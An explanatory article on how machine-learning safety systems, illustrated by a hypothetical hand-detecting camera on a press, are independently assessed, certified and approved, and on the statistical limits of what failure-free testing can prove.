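# Independent certification and deployment approval for AI in safety-critical systems

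## From draft design to permission to operate: who decides what

Independent certification and deployment approval are steps between the design of a safety-critical system and its daily use. A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft's controls or a reactor's shutdown system, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause other serious harm. Engineers now build some of these systems with machine learning, in which a training process adjusts a program's internal numbers to fit a large set of examples, without a programmer having to write out the rules. An AI protective system uses machine learning to detect a danger and then warn people, stop a machine or shield someone from harm.

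Before anyone relies on a safety-critical AI system, engineers design it and assessors who had no part in the design judge the evidence for its safety. A certifier may attest that it meets stated requirements, a public authority may permit its sale or use, and someone at the site decides to switch it on. These people are answering different questions, so a yes from one doesn't settle the others, even though all of these steps are commonly called "approval".

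### One camera, from first drawing to scrap

In a hypothetical factory, a worker feeds metal blanks by hand into a press that stamps them into brackets. A small company proposes to mount a camera above the stamping tool and train a neural network, the usual form of machine learning for images, to detect hands. The system would brake the press when a hand came too near the tool.

At this point the camera is a draft design, which records how its makers intend the system to work and which nobody outside the company has yet accepted. The engineers write down the concept, an analysis of what could go wrong and a specification of what the system has to achieve. For example, if a hand moves at up to 2 metres per second, the camera and network take 0.1 seconds to react, and the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand can travel 0.6 metres before the press stops. The system therefore has to react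 to any hand within 60 centimetres of the tool, plus a margin. This calculation is correct but proves very little, because the hand speed and the stopping time are assumptions.

Next the company checks its own work, a step engineers call verification. The general international standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. The final draft of its first edition (IEC, 1997) describes verification as the makers demonstrating, by review, analysis or test, that the results of each phase meet that phase's requirements. For the camera, this means timing the brake, running the network on images that were not used in its training, and writing a verification report. The report can show that the camera meets its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. For example, if nobody considered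 a second worker who reaches in from behind the press, the camera can pass every test and still leave that worker unprotected.

Independent assessment is done by people who did not produce the evidence and do not answer to those who did. Under clause 8 of the standard, assessors have access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. They look at every phase and must make an assessment before the hazard is present, which here means before anyone stands at a live press. Finally, they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

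Assessors in the process industry spot-check the main documents and do not read everything, according to Lundteigen (2026) in *Functional Safety*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. One or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on the visit and interviews. A favourable report therefore rests on a sample, and it is only advice because the assessors have no power to put a system into operation.

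A certifier formally states that a defined version of the product meets stated requirements, which helps a buyer who cannot repeat the examination. But a product can meet a standard and still be wrong for the job, and the camera's certifier has never seen this factory's press. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a study group for the British nuclear industry's safety advisers, concluded that conformity with the standards of the time could not on its own confirm fitness for purpose.

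Legal approval is permission that a product needs before anyone may sell or use it, given by a public authority or a body the law empowers. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a route to approval for machine-learning safety components in EU machinery. A notified body (an organisation that a member state designates to assess products before sale) examines the product, and the manufacturer then issues a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. A camera that detects hands in a press may then go on sale, but no factory has to buy or use it, because the notified body assessed the camera in general, not its use on a particular press. A factory manager may know that the workers wear grey gloves the same colour as the tool. Or the press may already have a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that stops the machine when a hand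 breaks one of them, and the manager may see no reason to replace it.

The deployment authority, the person or body entitled to put a system into use at a given place and to withdraw it, therefore decides whether to switch it on. In this example, that is the plant manager, acting for the factory. The factory is the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for the installation's safety. The manager signs a release for this press, with conditions on lighting, gloves and lens cleaning. The signature records who accepted the remaining risk and on what grounds, but adds no evidence about the camera.

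Daily use then produces more evidence, some of which may justify withdrawal. Locherer and colleagues suggest that engineers monitor a running system with indicators, each tied to a particular safety claim. For a system that detects people, their example threshold is five missed detections in successive frames, after which engineers look for the cause. At 30 frames a second, five frames last a sixth of a second, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 33 centimetres. Engineers can learn from the indicator that their safety argument is flawed, but too late to protect the hand. Counting missed detections also requires a second sensor, or a person who reviews the recordings, to establish that a hand was there when the network found none.

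If the manager takes the camera out, the factory logs the event and the maker writes an analysis. The factory cannot tell what caused the fault from the removal or the log alone. The press is also unsafe without its guard, so the factory has to refit the light curtain or stop production.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for the camera covers one version, one use and one operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which its evidence counts. It is limited to these because the tests ran on only one version of the network. They involved hands at a press, so they provide no evidence about feet near a saw, and they used a certain range of light and certain gloves.

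Limits of this type are older than AI. Lundteigen gives the example of a programmable controller from ABB that TÜV SÜD has certified for safety use. Its safety manual restricts what buyers may do with it. The restrictions depend on the safety integrity level, a four-step scale in IEC 61508 for how reliably a safety function must work, with level 4 the strictest. For instance, engineers may program functions up to level 3 as function block diagrams, but may use sequential function charts only up to level 2. If a buyer ignores the manual, no certificate covers the resulting safety system, even though the controller itself is certified.

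For a trained network, the version is usually the first of these limits to cause trouble. Suppose the maker retrains the network to cope with grey gloves, and the new network is larger and takes 0.05 seconds longer to process each image. The hand now travels another 10 centimetres before the press stops, so the 60-centimetre boundary is no longer safe, even though detection has improved.

### How far the assessor should stand from the designer

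Engineers commonly distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence. Assessors are technically independent if they took no part in the design or its tests and analyse the problem afresh with their own methods. They are managerially independent if they choose what to examine and report to someone other than the project's manager. They are financially independent if the project cannot cut their budget or fee because of an unwelcome finding. A colleague from another team at the camera company may well be technically independent but lack the other two kinds. An outside firm is more independent, but the maker often chooses and pays it, so even a firm with no other tie to the project has a reason to keep the maker as a customer.

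IEC 61508 uses a coarser scale of independence, with three levels of assessor: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. The worse the consequences if the system fails when needed, the more independent the assessor has to be. The 1997 version of the standard recommends the following minimum levels.

| Typical consequence of failure | Familiar, simpler design | Novel or complex design |
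|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

A crushed hand is a serious permanent injury, so the press belongs in the second row. The factors that point to the right-hand column include lack of experience with similar designs, complexity, and a novel design or technology. Most of these apply to a camera with a neural network, so the company should bring in at least a separate department. A second table applies the same grades to safety integrity levels 1 to 4 for the design and build phases. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows that the 2010 edition of the standard keeps the three grades.

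The grades in the table allow some flexibility. A company may go below the minimum if it sets out its reasons. Where the table requires an independent "organisation", a large company can use its own assessors if their management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small company may have to hire outsiders even where the table requires only an independent person.

The obvious objection to independent review is that outsiders know the system less well than the people who built it, and they add delay and expense. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent panel commissioned by the Prime Minister, wrote in its interim report of "huge delays and ballooning costs, often for marginal benefit". The government has since accepted all 47 recommendations of the final report. nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), which reprints parts of an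 article by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, gives the central finding that the system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted, and that the documents arguing for a plant's safety had grown longer and more complex.

Defenders of independent assessment can grant that outsiders know less and still argue that familiarity leads to mistakes too. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) calls this danger self-confirmation bias, the habit of finding in one's own work what one expects to find. Intertek sells assessments and so has an interest in the argument, but the press example supports it. The engineers who forgot the second worker left that worker out of the hazard analysis, and then out of the specification and the tests. An outsider needs no knowledge of neural networks to ask who else stands near the press. For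 questions that do need inside knowledge, the assessors' right to question everyone on the project partly makes up for what they don't know.

Intertek reports that companies run into delay and rework when they discover late in a project that their assessors sit inside the delivery team. Planning for independence at the start avoids this. The Taskforce's findings concern excess paperwork and regulators duplicating each other's work, not whether assessors should be independent. The objection to independent assessment still has force, because outsiders cannot learn in a week what the designers learned in two years, and their spot checks will miss things that an insider would know to look for. Littlewood and colleagues wanted the British nuclear industry to review how it organised independent assessment in the light of practice elsewhere, and pointed to the designated engineering representatives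 of American aviation. These engineers check compliance on the authority's behalf and often work for the manufacturer, an arrangement that gives up some managerial and financial independence in return for knowledge.

### The safety case

In many industries, assessors read a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Locherer and colleagues divide it into claims, argument and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system or its safety. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a measurement or a test result, and the argument gives reasons to think the evidence supports it. Whoever writes the safety case starts with one broad claim and keeps dividing it until each part is small enough for a piece of evidence to settle.

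For the camera, the broad claim might be that the press will not close on a hand during normal loading. An engineer could divide this into three narrower claims: the network detects every hand that crosses the boundary, the press stops within 0.2 seconds of the signal, and a dead camera stops the press. Brake measurements provide direct evidence about the stopping time, and an engineer can test the dead-camera claim by pulling out the camera's cable. The detection claim is much harder to support and has to be divided again, into claims that the test images show lighting and gloves like the factory's, that people labelled those images correctly, and that the network missed few enough hands. How few misses are acceptable, and how many images are needed to show it, are statistical questions.

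The writers also have to explain why the parts add up to the whole, and good reviewers often find weaknesses in this explanation. Someone who asks about the worker behind the press is pointing out a missing claim, not disputing the brake measurements or the cable test.

A safety case lets an assessor test claims, reasoning and evidence separately, without testing the complete system again. Locherer and colleagues think this makes it the best route to approval for AI safety components, though they concede that turning a safety requirement into a measurable property of a trained model is very hard. A safety case also goes out of date. DNV (2026), a Norwegian company that sells assurance services, argues that operators of systems containing AI need to keep renewing the evidence behind each claim, because models, data and operating conditions all change.

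### What machine learning changes for a reviewer

A reviewer of conventional safety software can check each requirement against the part of the program that fulfils it, but this is mostly impossible with a trained network. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, traces the difficulty to the specification. Engineers use machine learning for tasks such as recognising a hand, where nobody can write down the right output for every possible input. If somebody could, ordinary software would probably be enough. The written requirement therefore stays general ("detect hands"), and the training data become the real specification. If the training images contain hardly any gloved hands, the company has in effect specified a system for bare hands, whatever its requirements document contains. Locherer and colleagues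 call this lack of a concrete relation between inputs and outputs the "semantic gap".

Without a full specification, a reviewer cannot list every possible failure. The network's errors are repeatable in principle, since the same image gives the same miss, but Adelard considers it essentially impossible to analyse systematically which inputs cause them and finds it more practical to treat them as random. Testing provides limited assurance because the network's output can change abruptly between inputs that look alike. Success on two similar images does not guarantee success on a third that lies between them.

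Neural networks are also harder to repair than conventional programs. A programmer who corrects one rule in a conventional program can usually retest just that rule and whatever depends on it. Retraining a network alters its behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled well, and for all but the simplest models nobody can predict the effect. The version that copes with grey gloves may have become worse at bare hands in dim light, and the company can only find out by repeating all the tests. If it retrains and retests many times with the same images, it also risks tuning the network to the test. Makers of systems that keep learning while in use would have to show that every possible future change is safe. Adelard thinks this is infeasible in most cases and assumes that training ends before deployment.

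All this weakens both parts of the British nuclear industry's method for justifying computer systems. The first, "production excellence", requires showing that the makers followed good practice at every step, but machine learning has little settled good practice. The second, "independent confidence building measures", requires a thorough independent examination of the system, which for a trained model often means testing it only from the outside.

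According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions because properties such as a correct specification and predictable behaviour are hard to achieve with AI. ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, describes risk factors and possible methods. A fuller successor is in development, and its part on examples of application was still a committee draft in April 2026.

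In the 1980s, Lundteigen recounts, many engineers doubted that programmable controllers could replace hard-wired relays in safety systems, arguing that software was less transparent, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. Industry now uses such controllers widely. Littlewood and colleagues likewise observed of ordinary software that a successful test supports only limited claims about future behaviour and that the effects of changes are hard to predict. Machine learning therefore differs from ordinary software partly in degree. But controllers became acceptable because engineers restricted safety software until it was simple enough for people to understand and verify in full, and a neural network that recognises hands does not allow that. Something else will have to make machine learning acceptable in these roles, perhaps a conventional device beside it that limits the damage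 when it is wrong.

### Designs and safety documents written by AI

Language models can now produce a design for the camera, its hazard analysis and a complete safety case in an afternoon. These documents have the same status as any other draft. They become part of the evidence when a responsible organisation has checked, adopted and signed them, and they then go through the same assessment as documents that people wrote.

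In September 2025, the magazine *New Civil Engineer* reported that the ONR was reviewing "AI-enhanced drafting" of nuclear safety assessments, according to the article's opening as it appears in *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a notice from the local anti-nuclear group Salisbury CND. The review is part of a revision of the Safety Assessment Principles, which ONR inspectors use to judge safety cases. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the ONR consulted the public on the revision from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December.

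Older rules already partly cover the use of AI tools in safety work. Clause 8 of the 1997 IEC text extends the assessment to the tools that engineers use in design or assessment, to a degree that depends on the tool's effect on safety. Its examples are compilers and computer-aided design systems, but a language model that drafts a hazard analysis fits the description well enough. However, examining a language model once gives an assessor less reason to rely on it than examining a compiler does, because the model may get one hazard analysis right and the next one wrong.

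Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) lists chat assistants that analyse or generate safety documents among the uses with minimal direct safety risk, but warns of significant effects if nobody checks AI-generated designs. The warning deserves more weight than the category, because the typical error of language models, according to Adelard's companion report, is "plausible yet wrong" output, which is not always easy to detect. A hazard analysis for the press might describe twenty real hazards well and omit the danger to the worker behind the machine. A reviewer who checks only the list will find nothing to correct, so somebody has to inspect the press itself to catch the omission.

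Assessors have started to use language models too. Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* reports that the ONR is experimenting with them to help inspectors find key information in safety cases more quickly, while the inspectors keep the regulatory decisions. This could save a good deal of reading, but it could also reduce technical independence. If a maker drafts a safety case with one model and the assessor searches it with the same model or a closely related one, both organisations may well miss the same gap, even though they have separate managers and budgets.

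## What a limited number of tests can support

The safety case for the press camera includes a claim that the network misses few enough hands, and that claim needs a numerical limit. For a protective system that acts only when danger arises, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails to act when it should. Here, a demand is a hand crossing the 60-centimetre boundary, and a failure is a hand that the network misses. Nobody can measure this probability directly, so the company has to run tests, count the misses and work out which probabilities are compatible with the count. Even the best possible result, no misses at all, supports only a fairly weak claim.

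### The bound from a clean run

Suppose the network misses a hand with probability p on each demand, and the company runs n tests that do not influence one another. The camera passes any one test with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad camera would probably slip at least once, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. To turn this into a limit, the company chooses a small risk α of being wrong and works out how bad a camera could be and still have a chance of α of passing everything. Solving (1 − p)^n = α gives:

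p = 1 − α^(1/n)

Any worse camera had less than an α chance of producing the clean run, so the company can state, at a confidence level of 1 − α, that the failure probability is at most 1 − α^(1/n). This limit is very close to 3/n at 95% confidence, where α is 0.05, and about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. The 3/n approximation is called the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

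After 1,000 tests without a miss, the company can claim that the camera misses fewer than 0.3% of hands. A camera that misses one hand in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. If hands cross the boundary 2,000 times a week, that camera will miss about two a week.

The confidence level describes the method. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the bounds it calculated would hold. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular camera is good enough. Calculating that chance requires some view, formed before the tests, of how good such cameras tend to be.

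The limits in the table below correspond to the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 for functions that act on demand, as *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out.

| Claim: fails on fewer than | Safety integrity level | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 10 | 1 | 29 | 44 |
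| 1 demand in 100 | 2 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 demand in 10,000 | 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. This is still practical for the press, because a mechanical arm that pushes a dummy hand towards the tool every ten seconds completes 29,956 tests in about 83 hours. If the press misses the hand even once, the run no longer supports the claim, though an assessor can instead set a target that allows some misses but requires more tests.

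Modest claims require few tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to control programs that learn by trial and error, and finds that about 45 clean episodes are enough to claim a failure probability below 5% at 90% confidence. But people often want to make stronger claims than their tests allow. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a language model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000. The model has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 test requests, and about a 12% chance on the largest test set in the review, which has 2,100.

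### Hours instead of demands

A flight-control computer runs continuously, so engineers state its reliability as a failure rate per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what an observer with no prior knowledge can conclude after such a system runs for t hours without failing.

The calculation uses Bayesian statistics. The observer begins with a prior, which is how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and then shifts belief towards the rates that made the observed result likely. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). An observer who at first treats all values of λ alike will, after t hours without failure, believe in each value in proportion to e^(−λt). Averaging over that belief gives the system a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After t hours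 without failure, it therefore has only an even chance of surviving another t hours, and about a 9% chance of surviving another 10t hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that an observer who treats all failure rates alike is unrealistic, because engineers know something about the systems they build. They therefore calculated what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must already believe that the chance is 46%, so the test adds very little to the observer's prior confidence.

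### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets the best-known requirement of this severity, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But an observer with no prior knowledge must see a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance that the next billion will also be failure-free. Supporting the required failure rate with 95% confidence takes three times as long. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) finds that programs that run on request likewise need about three billion failure-free runs to support a failure probability of one in a billion.

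Testing many copies of a system at once helps less than one might expect. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

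Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether engineers could establish the required reliability by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, and those that remain appear more and more rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

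Systems that act rarely are much easier to test, because engineers can simulate demands faster than they occur in operation. If a shutdown system has to act once a year and fails on one demand in 10,000, it fails about once in 88 million hours, and 29,956 tests without a failure are enough to support the one-in-10,000 claim. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing, at a tenth of a second per test, could show that a system with one input a month meets even their one-in-a-billion requirement. They did not expect this to help many people. Flight controls take in new data ten or more times a second, slower systems usually need longer to test each input, and someone still has to check whether each answer was right.

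### What other evidence adds

If tests cannot support the claim, an engineer may point to the way the system was made. In the simplest form of this argument, given by Littlewood and Strigini, a company has used the same development method on n earlier products, and all of them turned out to be as reliable as intended. For someone who started with no knowledge of the method's success rate, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product falls short by some unknown amount. This estimate is generous, because few companies have measured whether their earlier products were as reliable as intended.

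Experience with similar products is hard to use as evidence because nobody knows how to measure similarity between programs. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, and if so, how similar. Some complex products have proved extremely reliable. The American Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this from long use of many copies, and that evidence doesn't exist yet when someone has to decide whether to switch on the first one.

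The case for diversity, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and a voting device follows the majority, depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million executions, with one execution a second. The chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they are not. Experiments have contradicted this assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Testing directly for rare joint failures takes as long as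 testing the complete system.

The same caution applies if the factory keeps its light curtain beside the camera. Suppose the camera fails on one demand in 1,000 and the curtain on one in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives a one in ten million chance that both fail, but this assumes the failures are independent, and oil mist could blind both at once. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, allows only the claim that the chance of both failing is no greater than the smaller figure, here one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini did not dispute that diversity makes systems safer, and the experiments showed a real gain, though a smaller one than the multiplication suggests.

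Combining all these kinds of evidence, with formal proof where possible, supports a somewhat stronger claim than testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini still expected it to fall well short of demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion. They preferred to design plants and vehicles so that no piece of software has to be that reliable. They pointed to the British nuclear industry, whose 1991 draft guidance did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

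Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their argument still valid. Contrary to a common reading, they wrote, they had never set one numerical limit for all software, because what an engineer can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Fast computers had also made very long simulated tests practical, so the concern had shifted from the number of tests to the equipment that runs them and judges the results.

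Littlewood and Strigini also described two groups who disagreed with them. Some engineers they respected rejected any use of failure probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Others accepted that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, and concluded that certifiers were right to check only whether developers had followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini replied that to defend its preferred practices, either group would have to argue that those practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat good practice as a measured failure rate, though it gives a certifier no more evidence.

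The British nuclear industry's two-part method requires good practice and an independent examination of the system. According to the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*, the ONR also recommends statistical testing for complex control and safety systems.

### What the bound takes for granted

The formula 1 − α^(1/n) holds only if the tests arise in the same way as real demands and are independent of each other, the testers recognise every failure, and the system stays the same. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

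The limit that tests can support depends on how closely they match actual use. Suppose 900 of the company's 1,000 clean tests used bare hands and 100 used grey gloves, but half of the hands at the factory wear gloves. The 100 gloved tests support a limit of only about 3%. The camera might therefore miss 3% of gloved hands, or 1.5% of all hands, which is five times the 0.3% that the company would claim from the total. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes that engineers correct for this in AI systems by modelling how often each class of situation occurs in use and weighting the test results to match. A study for the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, took its test conditions from a reactor's risk assessment so that they resembled the emergencies in which the safety system would have to act.

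Neither method can include a situation that nobody thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood describe industrial software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's records of past use contain no such episodes, so a buyer who relies on them sees no failures, but the software will fail if the buyer's plant produces that combination. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer.

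Unnoticed failures weaken the claim in proportion. If the company's checkers notice only half of the misses, a camera that misses 0.6% of hands looks like one that misses 0.3%, so 1,000 apparently clean tests support a limit of 0.6% rather than 0.3%. More tests can make up for this if the checkers overlook misses at random, but not if they always overlook a particular kind, such as a grey glove against a grey tool that they cannot see in the picture either.

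Images from a camera may not be independent trials. A thousand images may come from 50 video clips of 20 frames each. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network that finds the hand in one will probably find it in the next. If each clip amounts to one trial, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 5.8%, rather than the 0.3% that a thousand independent trials would give.

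If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, more tests without failures can lower the assessor's confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered an assessor who is 75% confident, before testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000, but suspects that the test results may be correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the claim first rises and then falls.

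A very long run of tests without a failure is unlikely even for a good system. One that fails once in 100,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, and almost no chance of passing a million. If the results are completely linked, however, the first success guarantees all the others. A system that fails slightly more often than a claimed limit of once in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. After enough successes, linked results become a more credible explanation than a good system passing independent tests. Results may be linked because the tests are all easy, or because the checking equipment has stopped detecting failures.

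Confidence does not collapse in this way if the assessor thinks the system may have no faults at all, since a perfect system also passes any number of tests. But confidence still has a ceiling, which Salako and Zhao's formula puts at 87.5% if the assessor sees a 70% chance that the system is perfect and a 10% chance that the test results are linked. An assessor might reasonably give some chance of perfection to a simple shutdown program, but hardly any to a neural network that recognises hands.

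The last condition is that the system tested is the one in use and that its failure probability stays constant. Dirt on the lens is enough to violate this condition, and so is a repair, because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure. The count of failure-free tests for the retrained network that copes with grey gloves therefore starts again from zero, unless the company can justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence.

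An assessor can express any of these doubts as a number. Suppose the tests would justify 95% belief in the claim if all the conditions held, and the assessor is 90% sure that they do. The assessor can then safely hold only about 86% belief in the claim (0.9 × 0.95). More tests can raise the 95% but not the 90%, so belief in the claim cannot safely exceed 90% however long the testing continues.

### Starting from the least favourable belief

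A Bayesian assessor can use knowledge from outside the tests but has to state a prior, and few people can honestly say how likely they find every possible failure probability. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way round this, which later authors call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

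In their example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 0.05% of demands. The assessor has not described the remaining 1% of belief, so the least favourable prior assigns all of it to the system always failing. It assigns the other 99% to the worst failure probability allowed, 0.05%. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or 1.05%. This is about 20 times the 0.05% bound, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

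If the system then passes 50 tests, the least favourable prior changes, because a system that always fails could not have passed them. The most damaging possibility is now a system that fails about once in 50 demands, which is often enough to matter but still leaves a 36% chance of passing all 50 tests. Because the assessor gave such systems only a 1% probability before testing, the chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.0573%, so the tests have removed nearly all the effect of the assessor's doubt.

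Further tests bring the figure down towards 0.05% but never below it, because the assessor has not said how likely each lower value is. To claim a lower figure, the assessor has to state another belief, such as the probability that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues thought that experts would find this easier to judge than an extremely small failure probability, since a simple design and a partial proof of correctness are reasons to think that the developers got everything right.

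Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a more general version of the problem. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges, states a belief for each range, and then observes some successes and perhaps some failures. They prove which prior gives the lowest chance of handling a chosen number of future demands without failure.

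They compared it with the uniform prior, a common choice that treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose an assessor wants to claim a 99.01% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Under the uniform prior, this takes 4,602 tests without a failure. The conservative assessor keeps only three facts from that prior: how much belief it places on failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The same claim then takes 46,861 tests without a failure.

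The tenfold difference arises because the three ranges leave the detailed shape of the prior open. At that point the least favourable prior places nearly all its initial belief on a system that fails about once in 4,200 demands. Such a system has a 98.9% chance of handling the next 46, just short of the target, and is reliable enough to pass thousands of tests. Testing must therefore continue until even this possibility is unlikely enough. The uniform prior spreads belief smoothly, so an assessor who uses it doesn't face this concentration of belief just short of the target. The uniform prior's figure of 4,602 tests therefore depends partly on details that the assessor may have had no reason to choose.

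One failure greatly increases the number of tests needed to support the claim, to 9,229 in total under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. Both figures assume that repairing the fault left the reliability unchanged, which is more cautious than ignoring the earlier tests and starting again. If the assessor's stated ranges are too coarse, no number of later successes can support the claim after a single failure.

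The method relies on stated beliefs that somebody has to justify, and an assessor who is overconfident about them will get an overconfident answer. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The prior that is least favourable for the next 46 demands may not be least favourable for a different claim about the same system, so the writer of a safety case cannot simply reuse the result for another claim. Like the simpler bound, their calculation also assumes independent tests, although earlier work by Salako and Zhao found that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

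### A proposed certificate for AI systems

In April 2026, Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed basing AI regulation on a statistical certificate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, they observe that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but do not specify what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it.

Their certificate has two stages. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. They regard this as a decision about values, like setting a speed limit, that engineers should not make alone. Second, the developer measures the system with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which do not need access to the network's internals.

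RoMA starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be made to with a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve's tail to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

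With the same number of copies, RoMA can estimate a much lower failure rate than counting clean tests could support. But it also has to assume that the bell curve holds far out in the tail, where few or no test results lie, and Butler and Finelli had warned against this kind of extrapolation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often fail the check for a bell curve when the disturbance consists of typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one such case, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the rates found by exact counting. That is close for many purposes, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

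Their worked example is a network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking, with a target failure rate of one in a billion per hour. They present it as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real braking system. For the sampling margin, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, and note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula gives about 2.3 billion billion images. Testing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The certificate may be practical for failure rates of one in 100 or one in 1,000, but the example is still subject to the limits that Butler and Finelli described.

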